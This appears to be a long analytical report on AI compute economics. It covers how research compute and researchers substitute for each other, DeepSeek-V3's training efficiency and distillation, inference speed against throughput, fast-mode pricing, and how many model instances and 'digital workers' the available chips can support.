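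Their alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. A larger model therefore makes each such experiment more expensive. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages, but the companies did not replace them with staff. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

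Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and a developer loses 90% of its research compute. If σ is 2.58, the developer keeps 46% of its research effort and can recover the rest by employing 2.5 times as many researchers. If σ is zero, it keeps 10%, and hiring more researchers does not help (own arithmetic).

The available data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, unless the press report counted many experiments as training.

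Still, the version with near-frontier experiments is more realistic. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method may also look unimpressive in a small test and become valuable only at large scale.

By the same formula, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute for both research and training can run as many experiments near the size of its own models as the rival can near the size of the rival's models (own inference). The smaller developer can keep improving its models but can't easily find out what works at ten times their size.

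The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model based partly on interviews and surveys, assumes that ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. By that rule, a developer that loses half its experiment compute keeps 76% of its research effort, and one that loses 90% keeps 40%. In the same model, 100 times as much coding labour only doubles research effort. Making up for a 90% cut in compute would therefore take more than 400 times as much coding labour (own arithmetic). The model's builders expect the quality of researchers to matter much more than their number. Their figures are judgements about moderate changes from current conditions, so they are less reliable for a 90% cut.

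AI agents can do some of the research, but they run on chips too, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, inference and training as separate points where a lack of compute could hold back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model. A better test would be to restrict researchers' compute and measure how much their progress slows. Epoch AI suggests this as future research.

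### What richer developers gain from the same methods

A new method can help a developer short of chips without bringing it closer to its rivals. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires a smaller investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction earlier for training data.

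Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with developers of different sizes. As efficiency improves, the developer with the most compute is the first to reach a new capability. Further improvement lets a developer with a moderate budget reach it too, but by then the largest developer has reached a higher level of capability.

If capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute, the gap between a richer developer and a poorer one with the same methods is:

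gap = k × log(compute of the richer ÷ compute of the poorer)

If two developers use the same more efficient method, it multiplies their effective compute by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. If the method saves more at larger scale, the gap widens. The gap narrows only if the developer with less compute has better methods or if its compute grows faster.

The compute of the richest developers is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

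Suppose a richer developer starts with ten times the compute of a poorer one, and both use methods that become three times as efficient each year. If the poorer developer's physical compute stays the same, its effective compute triples in a year. If the richer developer also triples its physical compute, its effective compute grows ninefold, and its lead grows from tenfold to thirtyfold (own arithmetic).

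Richer developers have a strong incentive to use efficiency gains to build smarter models. CSIS reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies do this when training gets cheaper, and often spend more in total.

A developer with fewer chips can have an advantage while its methods remain secret, but Chinese developers have published many of theirs. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute than an earlier standard method. In Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), a research lead at OpenAI credits GRPO with speeding up reinforcement learning research at most US labs.

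Hugging Face argues that the chip shortage probably encouraged researchers in China to develop more efficient methods. Its examples include GRPO and multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's way of shrinking the KV cache. A shortage does give researchers a reason to work on efficiency, but nobody knows what the same people would have achieved with more chips.

Some methods do help the developer with less computing power more. For example, software that works around slow links between chips is less useful to a rival whose links are fast. Many products also need only a fixed level of ability. A developer that wants to translate documents or answer routine questions can benefit fully from the access effect, however far ahead its rivals are.

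### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the strongest evidence that chips don't decide everything. DeepSeek trained it on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.788 million chip-hours. By the six-times rule, the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On all 2,048 chips, it would have lasted about 57 days. Xu and colleagues' calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, comes to nearly 27 million H100 chip-hours, almost ten times as many (own arithmetic).

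Most of the difference comes from the model's design. If all of V3's parameters were active, the same text would take 18 times as much calculation (own arithmetic). But the model would also be better, so the true gain in efficiency is less than 18-fold. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from other studies that mixture-of-experts designs need about half as much calculation for the same performance.

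DeepSeek also trained with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of 16-bit ones and double the chip's peak speed. But averaged over all its chip-hours, V3 achieved only about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second on each chip, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak and a sixth of its 8-bit peak (own arithmetic). The true rate was somewhat higher, since the hours include later stages of training and the six-times rule leaves out some of the work. Even so, DeepSeek saved chip-hours by training a model that needed little calculation, not by getting unusually high performance from each chip.

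DeepSeek had to work hard to keep the H800s busy, because Nvidia had slowed the links between them to comply with export rules. Splitting the calculation inside each layer would have put the heaviest load on these links, so DeepSeek avoided it. Instead, it divided the layers among 16 successive groups of chips and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. This required cutting memory use during training.

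This division leaves chips idle at times and causes delays from traffic between servers, so DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe to reduce both. It staggers two batches of work so that chips calculate for one while data for the other moves between servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) adds that each server has eight fast network cards, which partly make up for the slower links inside it.

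The widely quoted cost of the run, about $5.6 million, is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It leaves out staff, the purchase of the chips, and the research and trial runs that led to V3. Hugging Face notes that an even smaller figure for R1, under $300,000, covers only the further training that turned V3 into a reasoning model.

DeepSeek had far more chips than the 2,048 in the V3 cluster. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it, had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the US controls began. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, later claimed that the two companies had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s) and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

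CSIS cites these figures but notes that they rely on anonymous sources. Nvidia could never legally sell H100s to China, so DeepSeek would have reason to conceal any it had. If the claim is right, the V3 run used about 4% of the Hopper chips (own arithmetic), and most of the rest were available for experiments or serving users. The servers' cost is not a fair measure of V3's cost either, since the servers last for years and do other work.

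V3 is good evidence that efficiency gains are large, but weaker evidence that they work at small scale, because its training run was about 250 times the size of the 2023 run that Gundlach and colleagues used in their calculation (own arithmetic). The H800 also matches the H100's arithmetic speed, and China could import it legally for about a year. V3 is therefore better evidence that developers can cope with slow links than that they can manage without strong chips. It also did not give DeepSeek a lasting advantage in methods, because US companies were already adapting its techniques by early 2025, according to CSIS.

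### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distillation, which means training its model (the student) to imitate worked answers from a stronger one (the teacher). This can take far less compute than reinforcement learning, where a model may need many failed attempts before it finds a good answer.

DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it had 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. This saves training compute only for developers who already have BERT, because training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute (own arithmetic).

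Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to approach an existing level of ability, but does much less to raise the highest level. If the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can produce a similar one with less compute. It doesn't let a developer using the same 10²⁵ FLOP surpass every existing model, because there is no better model to use as the teacher.

Generating training data with a teacher model takes little compute compared with a large training run. A teacher with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, or about 2% of a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (own arithmetic). If the student's developer buys these tokens from a rival, the rival's chips generate them. A rich company can use its own unreleased models as teachers, while a poor one usually depends on a competitor's service or on models that others have published.

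Nobody outside these companies knows how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation, meaning training on the outputs of American models. *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that unauthorised distillation from closed American models contributed at most a small part of K3's performance, and attributes its success to Moonshot's work on data, designs and training environments. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, gives distillation a larger role. It accepts that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, but argues that distillation makes the last and most expensive step towards the frontier much cheaper.

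These views differ less than they seem, because a small contribution to a model's total ability can still be a large part of its lead over other open models. Neither source measures that contribution. The student model's dependence on a teacher is more certain. Stricter enforcement by American companies would make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, though Sequoia Capital doubts that it would stop the practice altogether. To stay close to the frontier, a student model also needs a new teacher each time the frontier moves, and someone must have the chips to train that teacher.

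## Speed: what decides how fast a deployed model answers

A trained model still needs chips for every answer it gives. Users notice how long the first token takes to appear and how quickly the rest follow. Vercel, a company that passes requests on to AI providers, lists 3.4 seconds to the first token and 47 tokens per second after that on its page *GPT-6 Astra*.

Those 47 tokens per second are the speed one user gets. Throughput is the number of tokens that a chip, a rack or a whole fleet produces per second for all its users. A rack that serves 1,000 people at 47 tokens per second each has a throughput of 47,000 tokens per second. Putting more users on the same rack usually raises its throughput but slows the responses each user gets. In a chip shortage, the operator can therefore keep the model from slowing down by serving fewer people.

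### From prompt to answer

Epoch AI breaks down the response time of Kimi K2.6, a model with 500 gigabytes of parameters, on a GB200 NVL72 rack with 576 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. The figures in this first part assume that the rack reaches its full rated speeds.

The first stage, prefill, processes the whole prompt in one pass. The rack reads the parameters once, in about 0.9 milliseconds, and needs about 1 millisecond for the arithmetic. Prefill also fills the KV cache, which for K2.6 takes about 280 megabytes per request, or 35 kilobytes per token.

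The second stage, decoding, writes the answer. Each token depends on the one before it, so the model must run 1,000 times in sequence. Each run, or step, reads the parameters and the user's cache again. Decoding takes about 870 milliseconds in total for one user, although the answer has only an eighth as many tokens as the prompt. Prices reflect some of this difference. OpenAI and Anthropic charge five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens on their leading models.

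Batching spreads the cost of reading the parameters over many users. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, describe the data that chips have to read for each token of one user's answer as:

data per token = parameters ÷ users + that user's cache

With 100 users on the rack, each token requires 5 gigabytes of parameters and 0.28 gigabytes of cache. With 870 users, the total falls from 5.3 gigabytes to about 0.85 (own arithmetic). Batching can't reduce the cache portion because each user has a different cache.

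Decoding leaves the calculating units largely idle. Chunked prefill uses these units to process new prompts, in pieces, while the rack writes answers for other users. This cuts the time for a batch of 870 requests from about 2.2 seconds (0.9 for the prompts and 1.3 for the answers) to about 1.3 seconds (own arithmetic).

With this overlap, a batch of B requests needs about 1.5 × B milliseconds of arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds of data movement. The two are equal at about 870 requests, the saturation point in the idealised model.

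Operators can also get more than one token from each step. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single step. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects, using a rule that leaves its own choice of words statistically unchanged. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the average number of tokens per step as:

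tokens per step = (1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a)

Here k is the number of guesses and a is the chance that the main model accepts each one. With four guesses and an 80% chance, a step yields about three tokens (own arithmetic). Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% between larger and smaller Llama models.

Epoch AI also assumes that speculative decoding triples decoding speed but multiplies total throughput by only 1.6 to 2, because the draft model doesn't speed up prompt processing. The gain disappears when arithmetic limits speed, since checking the draft model's guesses takes extra calculation. Speculative decoding therefore helps most on a lightly loaded rack.

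### The ceiling for one user

Besides cutting arithmetic speed to 65% of its rating and bandwidth to 30%, Epoch AI's fit to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 adds a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which covers communication between chips, scheduling and uneven use of experts. These corrections put a ceiling on the speed of any one user (own arithmetic):

0.87 ms ÷ 0.30 + 5 ms = 7.9 ms per step, or 127 tokens per second

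Speculative decoding at three tokens per step would raise the maximum speed to about 380 tokens per second. Without it, more than half of each step is fixed delay, which faster memory does not shorten.

The ceiling of 127 tokens per second applies to a rack serving about 100 users or more. With one user, the rack can skip the experts that the current token doesn't need and read about 16 gigabytes instead of 500. The ceiling would then be almost 200 tokens per second, and the fixed delay would take up nearly all of the time (own arithmetic).

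The fixed delay is uncertain. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) measured how long the host, the ordinary processor that controls the accelerators, takes per step. On GB300s it took 1.5 to 10.9 milliseconds, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure of 5. But the study assumes the accelerators can work during that time, so it treats host time as a minimum length for the step. If K2.6's delay works the same way, the ceiling is between 92 and 345 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

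The same study measured a memory bandwidth of 7.4 terabytes per second on the GB300, or 92% of the rated 8. Since the memory can run at much more than 30% of its rated speed, most of the shortfall in Epoch AI's fit must come from communication, software and other waiting.

Erdil explains why an operator can't remove the ceiling by adding chips. Splitting a model over more chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges between chips in every layer. For Meta's Llama 3 70B at 16-bit precision on N H100s, a simplified version of the model gives:

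time per token (ms) = 42 ÷ N + 0.64 × (√N − 1)

Eight chips would produce about 155 tokens per second for one user, and 26 chips would reach the maximum of about 234. With 100 chips, the speed would fall to about 160, because the exchanges would take up most of the time (own arithmetic).

At the best number of chips, speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20%. Results from Groq's chips support this estimate. The chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100. The cube root of 24 is 2.9 (own arithmetic), and the fastest Groq service was two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia one.

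*RoofLang* (2026), which also models the trade-off between speed and throughput, finds instead that the highest decoding speed depends mainly on how fast memory can deliver the active parameters. That may hold for a large model on a few chips. But Epoch AI's fit for K2.6 on a full rack supports Erdil's view that delays matter more, at least while contexts are short.

### Speed under load

Most users get speeds far below the ceiling. In spot checks for Epoch AI's May 2026 article, K2.6 ran at about 35 tokens per second on Moonshot's own service, GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. Moonshot's hardware is not public, so weaker chips may explain part of the gap for K2.6. Operators also have a strong reason to stay well below the ceiling, because a rack running near it produces very few tokens in total.

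Applying Epoch AI's three corrections to the K2.6 example gives this approximate formula, without speculative decoding (own calculation):

time per step (ms) = 5 + the larger of (2.9 + 0.0017 × users) and (0.0023 × users)

The first expression in brackets is data movement and the second is arithmetic. They produce the following figures:

| Users on the rack | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
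|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 178,000 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 302,000 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 391,000 |

The first few thousand users slow one another only a little and raise throughput a great deal. Beyond about 4,500 users, arithmetic becomes the limit, and each additional user mostly slows the others. This threshold is much higher than the 870 users in the idealised model because the fixed delay and slow data movement add time that all users share.

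Epoch AI's best-known figures for the rack, 870 users and 400,000 tokens per second, therefore do not describe the same situation. Dividing 400,000 by 870 gives 460 tokens per second for each user, well above the ceiling. The 870 comes from the idealised model and the 400,000 from the corrected one, which assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. At that minimum, a rack producing 400,000 tokens per second would have about 11,400 users (own arithmetic).

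The figures for a full rack are extrapolated, because the largest tests of K2.5 and K2.6 ran on systems much smaller than an NVL72. The uncorrected model overestimated the 111 runs by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The general shape of the trade-off is more reliable than any single row in the table.

Tests on a much smaller system show the same pattern. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) ran a compressed model of about 70 billion parameters on one Nvidia card, with prompts of about 512 tokens and answers of 256. The speed column gives the fifth percentile, so about 95% of requests were faster. The waiting time is the 95th percentile, so about 5% of requests waited longer.

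| Simultaneous requests | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per request | Seconds to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16.9 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 93 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| 16 | 128 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| 24 | 121 | 5.3 | 37.3 |

Increasing the load from one simultaneous request to 16 multiplied the card's output by eight and cut the speed of each answer by a little more than half. At 24 requests, every measure got worse, including total output. Overloading a real system can therefore reduce its throughput, whereas the simple formula predicts only that throughput will stop growing. The wait for the first token also grew much faster than the time per token, so users of an overloaded service may notice the wait before they notice slow text.

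Operators accept lower speeds for each user because serving more requests at once saves money. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for China, in which the cost per token fell 2.6-fold as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. To compare systems fairly, engineers fix either the speed per user or the total throughput. For example, *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) reports the highest total throughput of an eight-chip server at 100, 125 and 150 tokens per second per user.

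### Losing racks and losing bandwidth

Suppose an operator has 100 identical racks, each serving K2.6 to 5,000 users, and then loses half the racks. The remaining racks work as before because each holds a complete copy of the model. If the operator keeps 5,000 users on each, every answer still arrives at 60 tokens per second, but the operator can serve only half as many people at once.

Speed falls if the operator refuses to turn anyone away and puts 10,000 users on each remaining rack. It also falls if the operator keeps 100 racks but has to use chips with half the memory bandwidth. The table compares these cases (own calculation from the formula above):

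| Situation | Answers in progress | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 racks | 500,000 | 60 |
| 50 racks, same number of users on each | 250,000 | 60 |
| 50 racks, twice as many users on each | 500,000 | 36 |
| 100 racks with half the bandwidth | 500,000 | 36 |

Doubling the load here cuts each user's speed by about 40% rather than half, because fuller racks produce more tokens in total. The loss depends on how full the racks were before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 users per rack reduces each user's speed by only 15%, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces it by about 45%. An operator with lightly loaded racks can therefore lose half of them with users barely noticing, but one whose racks were already full has to choose between slow service and fewer users.

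In Erdil's analysis, it is better to send extra requests to another copy of the model once arithmetic becomes the limit. During a shortage, there may be no other copy with spare capacity.

Weaker chips lower the ceiling itself. With half the bandwidth and the same fixed delay, K2.6's ceiling falls from 127 to 93 tokens per second, even on a nearly empty rack. An eight-chip H200 server has 38.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, one fifteenth of the NVL72's. At 30% efficiency, it would take 43 milliseconds to read the parameters, which, with the fixed delay, limits each user to about 21 tokens per second. Its efficiency may be higher because eight chips spend less time communicating than 72. At 60%, the ceiling would be 37 tokens per second (own arithmetic).

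An operator can recover some of the speed lost to weaker chips by spreading each copy of the model over more of them. Erdil calculates the best possible speed for Llama 3 70B at 8-bit precision on three generations of Nvidia chips. It is 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s, 132 on 32 A100s and 105 on 102 of the much older V100s. The V100s reach more than two thirds of the H100s' speed, but each copy takes more than four times as many chips, so the operator can run fewer copies on a given number of chips.

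Published speeds from 2026 suggest that leading providers did not let their main models keep getting slower in response to the shortage. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, compared with Epoch AI's 40 to 45 for Opus 4.7 in the spring. GPT-6 Astra writes 47 tokens per second, compared with 30 to 35 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs 20% less (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). These figures come from different sources and the models differ in design, so they don't measure the effect of the shortage. But they are consistent with providers adding better chips and limiting usage when they run short.

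### The price of faster tokens

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI sold faster versions of the same models. Anthropic introduced its fast mode in February for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that it was 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode and cost six times as much. By June, fast mode on the newer Opus 4.8 cost $50 per million output tokens, a third of its price on Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

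By November, fast service usually cost twice the standard price. The table gives prices per million output tokens. The standard prices come from The Decoder, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Franzen and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the later fast prices come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Model | Standard | Fast | Price ratio | Claimed speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.5 |
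| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $80 | 2 | up to 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | 2 | not stated |

OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also advertises speeds for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol that are up to 2.5 times higher and more consistent when demand peaks.

A factor of two is close to what one would expect from the K2.6 example. Reducing the number of users on a rack from 10,000 to 2,000 raises each user's speed from 36 to 89 tokens per second, or 2.5-fold. It also cuts the rack's output from 356,000 to 178,000 tokens per second, so each token costs twice as much to produce (own calculation). The match could be a coincidence, since neither company discloses its hardware or how many users share it. But the example shows that a provider could offer such a service without better chips, by putting fewer users on each rack. By the same reasoning,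 February's sixfold price was either well above cost or reflected a much less efficient way of reaching that speed.

Fast modes therefore use more of a provider's chip capacity for each token. A provider short of chips has to limit them, and Anthropic gives fast mode its own usage limits. A customer who reaches these limits drops back to standard speed and price until they reset. A customer who switches to fast mode mid-conversation also pays full price for all the text so far, because the two modes keep separate caches and fast mode has to start with a new prefill.

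Customers whose work can wait can save money instead. OpenAI charges half the standard price for its Batch and Flex services. Providers can use such work to fill racks in quiet hours, when fewer users would otherwise share the cost of reading the parameters. Aun and colleagues prove that no meter can charge a fixed amount for each request, regardless of other traffic, and still match the true cost exactly. A provider that sells tokens at a fixed price bears the risk that its racks will be half empty.

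How much customers value speed is unclear. Erdil found that the speeds providers offered in 2024 made sense if the value of a token grew with about the cube of its speed. Such a customer would value a token about 16 times as much at 2.5 times the speed, and would never choose standard mode to save half the price (own arithmetic). Many customers evidently do choose it. The cube relationship may fit a person waiting for a reply better than a program working overnight, and Anthropic recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks.

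### From slow tokens to slow tasks

At 50 tokens per second, a short answer of 300 tokens takes six seconds, and most people read more slowly than that. Speed matters more when the model reasons at length or works as an agent, since nobody reads most of those tokens and the task can't finish until the model has written them. Opus 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, which takes about 40 minutes at 52.8 tokens per second. At 2.5 times that speed it would take 16 minutes, and if speed fell by 40%, as in the crowded racks above, it would take 67 minutes (own arithmetic).

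A developer that uses longer reasoning to make up for less training compute makes its users wait longer. If the model has to generate twice as many tokens in sequence, the task takes twice as long. Making several separate attempts can use the same compute in less time because the attempts can run in parallel, which suits a developer with many slow chips.

Long contexts also slow down every token. K2.6's cache for each user grows from 0.28 gigabytes at 8,000 tokens to about 4.5 at 128,000. With 1,000 users at the longer length, and their prompts already processed, the rack's caches hold nine times as much data as the parameters, and each user's speed falls from 105 tokens per second to about 30 (own calculation). Processing new prompts adds to the load, because the arithmetic that relates each token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI estimated that making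 the prompt 16 times as long, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, reduces the output of the same chips by a factor of 40.

The effect depends heavily on how a model stores its context. Erdil compares DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, with Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model that needs about 360. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the chips running Mistral Large 2 read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. The model's parameters take up 244 gigabytes, so with more than seven users the caches together are larger than the parameters. Adding users does not reduce the amount of cache read per token, because each user brings another cache. On H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone would cost about $6 per million output tokens.

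Memory bandwidth thus matters more for long contexts than for short ones, and a fleet of low-bandwidth chips falls further behind as agents' contexts grow. OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra partly reflect this, with the input price doubling and the output price rising by half when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text because the chips can skip most of the prefill, but that text still slows decoding. Aun and colleagues analysed a typical short job, with 1,800 input tokens and 420 output tokens on a small Llama model, and found that reading back the stored context made up 42% of the cost.

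An agent's work consists of many such steps. Suppose it needs 50 steps of 2,000 tokens each, and each step depends on the result of the last. Generating the tokens takes 28 minutes at 60 tokens per second and 46 minutes at 36. A second copy of the model can't shorten this chain, though it could work on another task or on an independent part of this one. Faster generation also doesn't reduce the time spent outside the model. If the agent spends another 28 minutes waiting for programs and tests to run, generating tokens 2.5 times as fast shortens the whole task by only 30% (own arithmetic).

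## How many copies can run at once, and how providers rationed them in 2026

A provider serves its users by running many copies of a model at the same time. An instance is one copy at work on one stream of tokens, and many instances share the same chips. The number that a fleet can run at any moment follows from its total output:

instances = fleet throughput ÷ speed per instance

A fleet that produces a million tokens per second when each instance runs at 50 tokens per second can run 20,000 instances at that speed, but usually fewer than 10,000 at 100, because serving each user faster lowers a rack's total output. On the GB200 rack in the Kimi K2.6 example, running each instance nearly three times as fast cuts the number of instances by nine tenths, so an instance count is of little use unless the speed is also given.

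### The world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025

Epoch AI applied its model of that rack to all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These 3.4 million chips, in 48,000 racks, made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that every rack runs K2.6, that each answer is 1,000 tokens long and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. This report calculated the last column by dividing the output by that minimum speed.

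| Prompt length (tokens) | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

That is about one instance for every 14 people on Earth with short prompts, and one for every 600 or slightly fewer with long prompts. Older and non-Nvidia chips would add to these totals, but by less than you would expect from their 60% share of computing power. If Blackwell's advantage in serving agents was the same then as in mid-2026, the other chips would raise the long-prompt total by a little over half (own arithmetic).

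The long-context figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI assumes each request is a single exchange, so a rack processes 128,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 it writes. An agent can keep most of its context in the KV cache between steps. If all the prompts were already in the cache, a rack could serve about 800 users at 35 tokens per second, and the 48,000 racks could serve about 38 million (own calculation).

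The same chips can run fewer copies of a larger model. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would be about 3.75 times as expensive to serve, and the same racks could run about 150 million instances of it with short prompts, or 4 million with long ones (own arithmetic).

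Longer reasoning has little direct effect on how many copies can run at once, but each copy finishes fewer tasks. Chips that generate 20 billion tokens per second can produce 20 million answers of 1,000 tokens every second. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, the same chips can produce only 2 million answers per second (own arithmetic).

Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run programs and coordinate their steps. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every 12 GPUs, according to Hindustan Times. A provider with enough GPUs can therefore still have too few CPUs to run agents.

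### Why an instance is not a worker

An instance that runs 24 hours a day at 35 tokens per second writes about 3 million tokens daily. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, gives two ways to convert tokens into human work. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, one instance does the thinking of 12 or 13 people (own arithmetic).

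The second conversion uses software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour working day corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. By that measure, the same instance does the work of between 0.4 and 4 people (own arithmetic).

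The two conversions differ by up to a factor of 30. Both apply only to tasks the model can do, and a person's job usually includes some it can't. An instance also produces nothing while it waits for a program to finish or for someone to answer a question.

Epoch AI used both conversions to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could run. It first estimated the company's output of tokens in two ways:

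- **From chips:** OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day at a utilisation of 5% to 30%. If GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, that yields roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
- **From usage:** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for customers who use the model through OpenAI's API (its interface for other companies' software), the total is 20 trillion.

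Epoch AI's median estimate is 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by human thinking speed gives 80 million workers, and dividing it by METR's token counts gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

OpenAI's capacity has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half of them served users, that is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the earlier figure. This would raise the median to about 13 million digital workers if nothing else changed (own arithmetic). The increase hardly matters given how wide the interval is, because the number of tokens a unit of work takes is far more uncertain than the number of chips OpenAI has.

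### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how many AI researchers a leading developer could run on its own chips in 2027. The forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research that year. Dean assumed that the developer would have 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and would use 6% of its share to run these researchers. The last row of the table is this report's own calculation and multiplies copies by speed.

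| | First quarter of 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each | 230 | 430 |
| Parameters, all active | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 258 million |

Total output grows 3.7-fold over the year. The developer's memory bandwidth grows 2.5-fold, and the rest of the increase comes from smaller models that perform better than the earlier, larger ones.

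Dean also calculated the two ends of the trade-off between copies and speed. A thousand of the assumed chips could run 440,000 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens per second each, with 20,000 tokens of context per copy. The same chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy would then be 30 times as fast, but the chips would produce 93% fewer tokens in total (own arithmetic).

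The hardware forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that 16 million were running and 20 million had been sold. Dean also expected the leading developer to have 9% of the world's compute around then, and OpenAI's estimated share was about 11% (own arithmetic).

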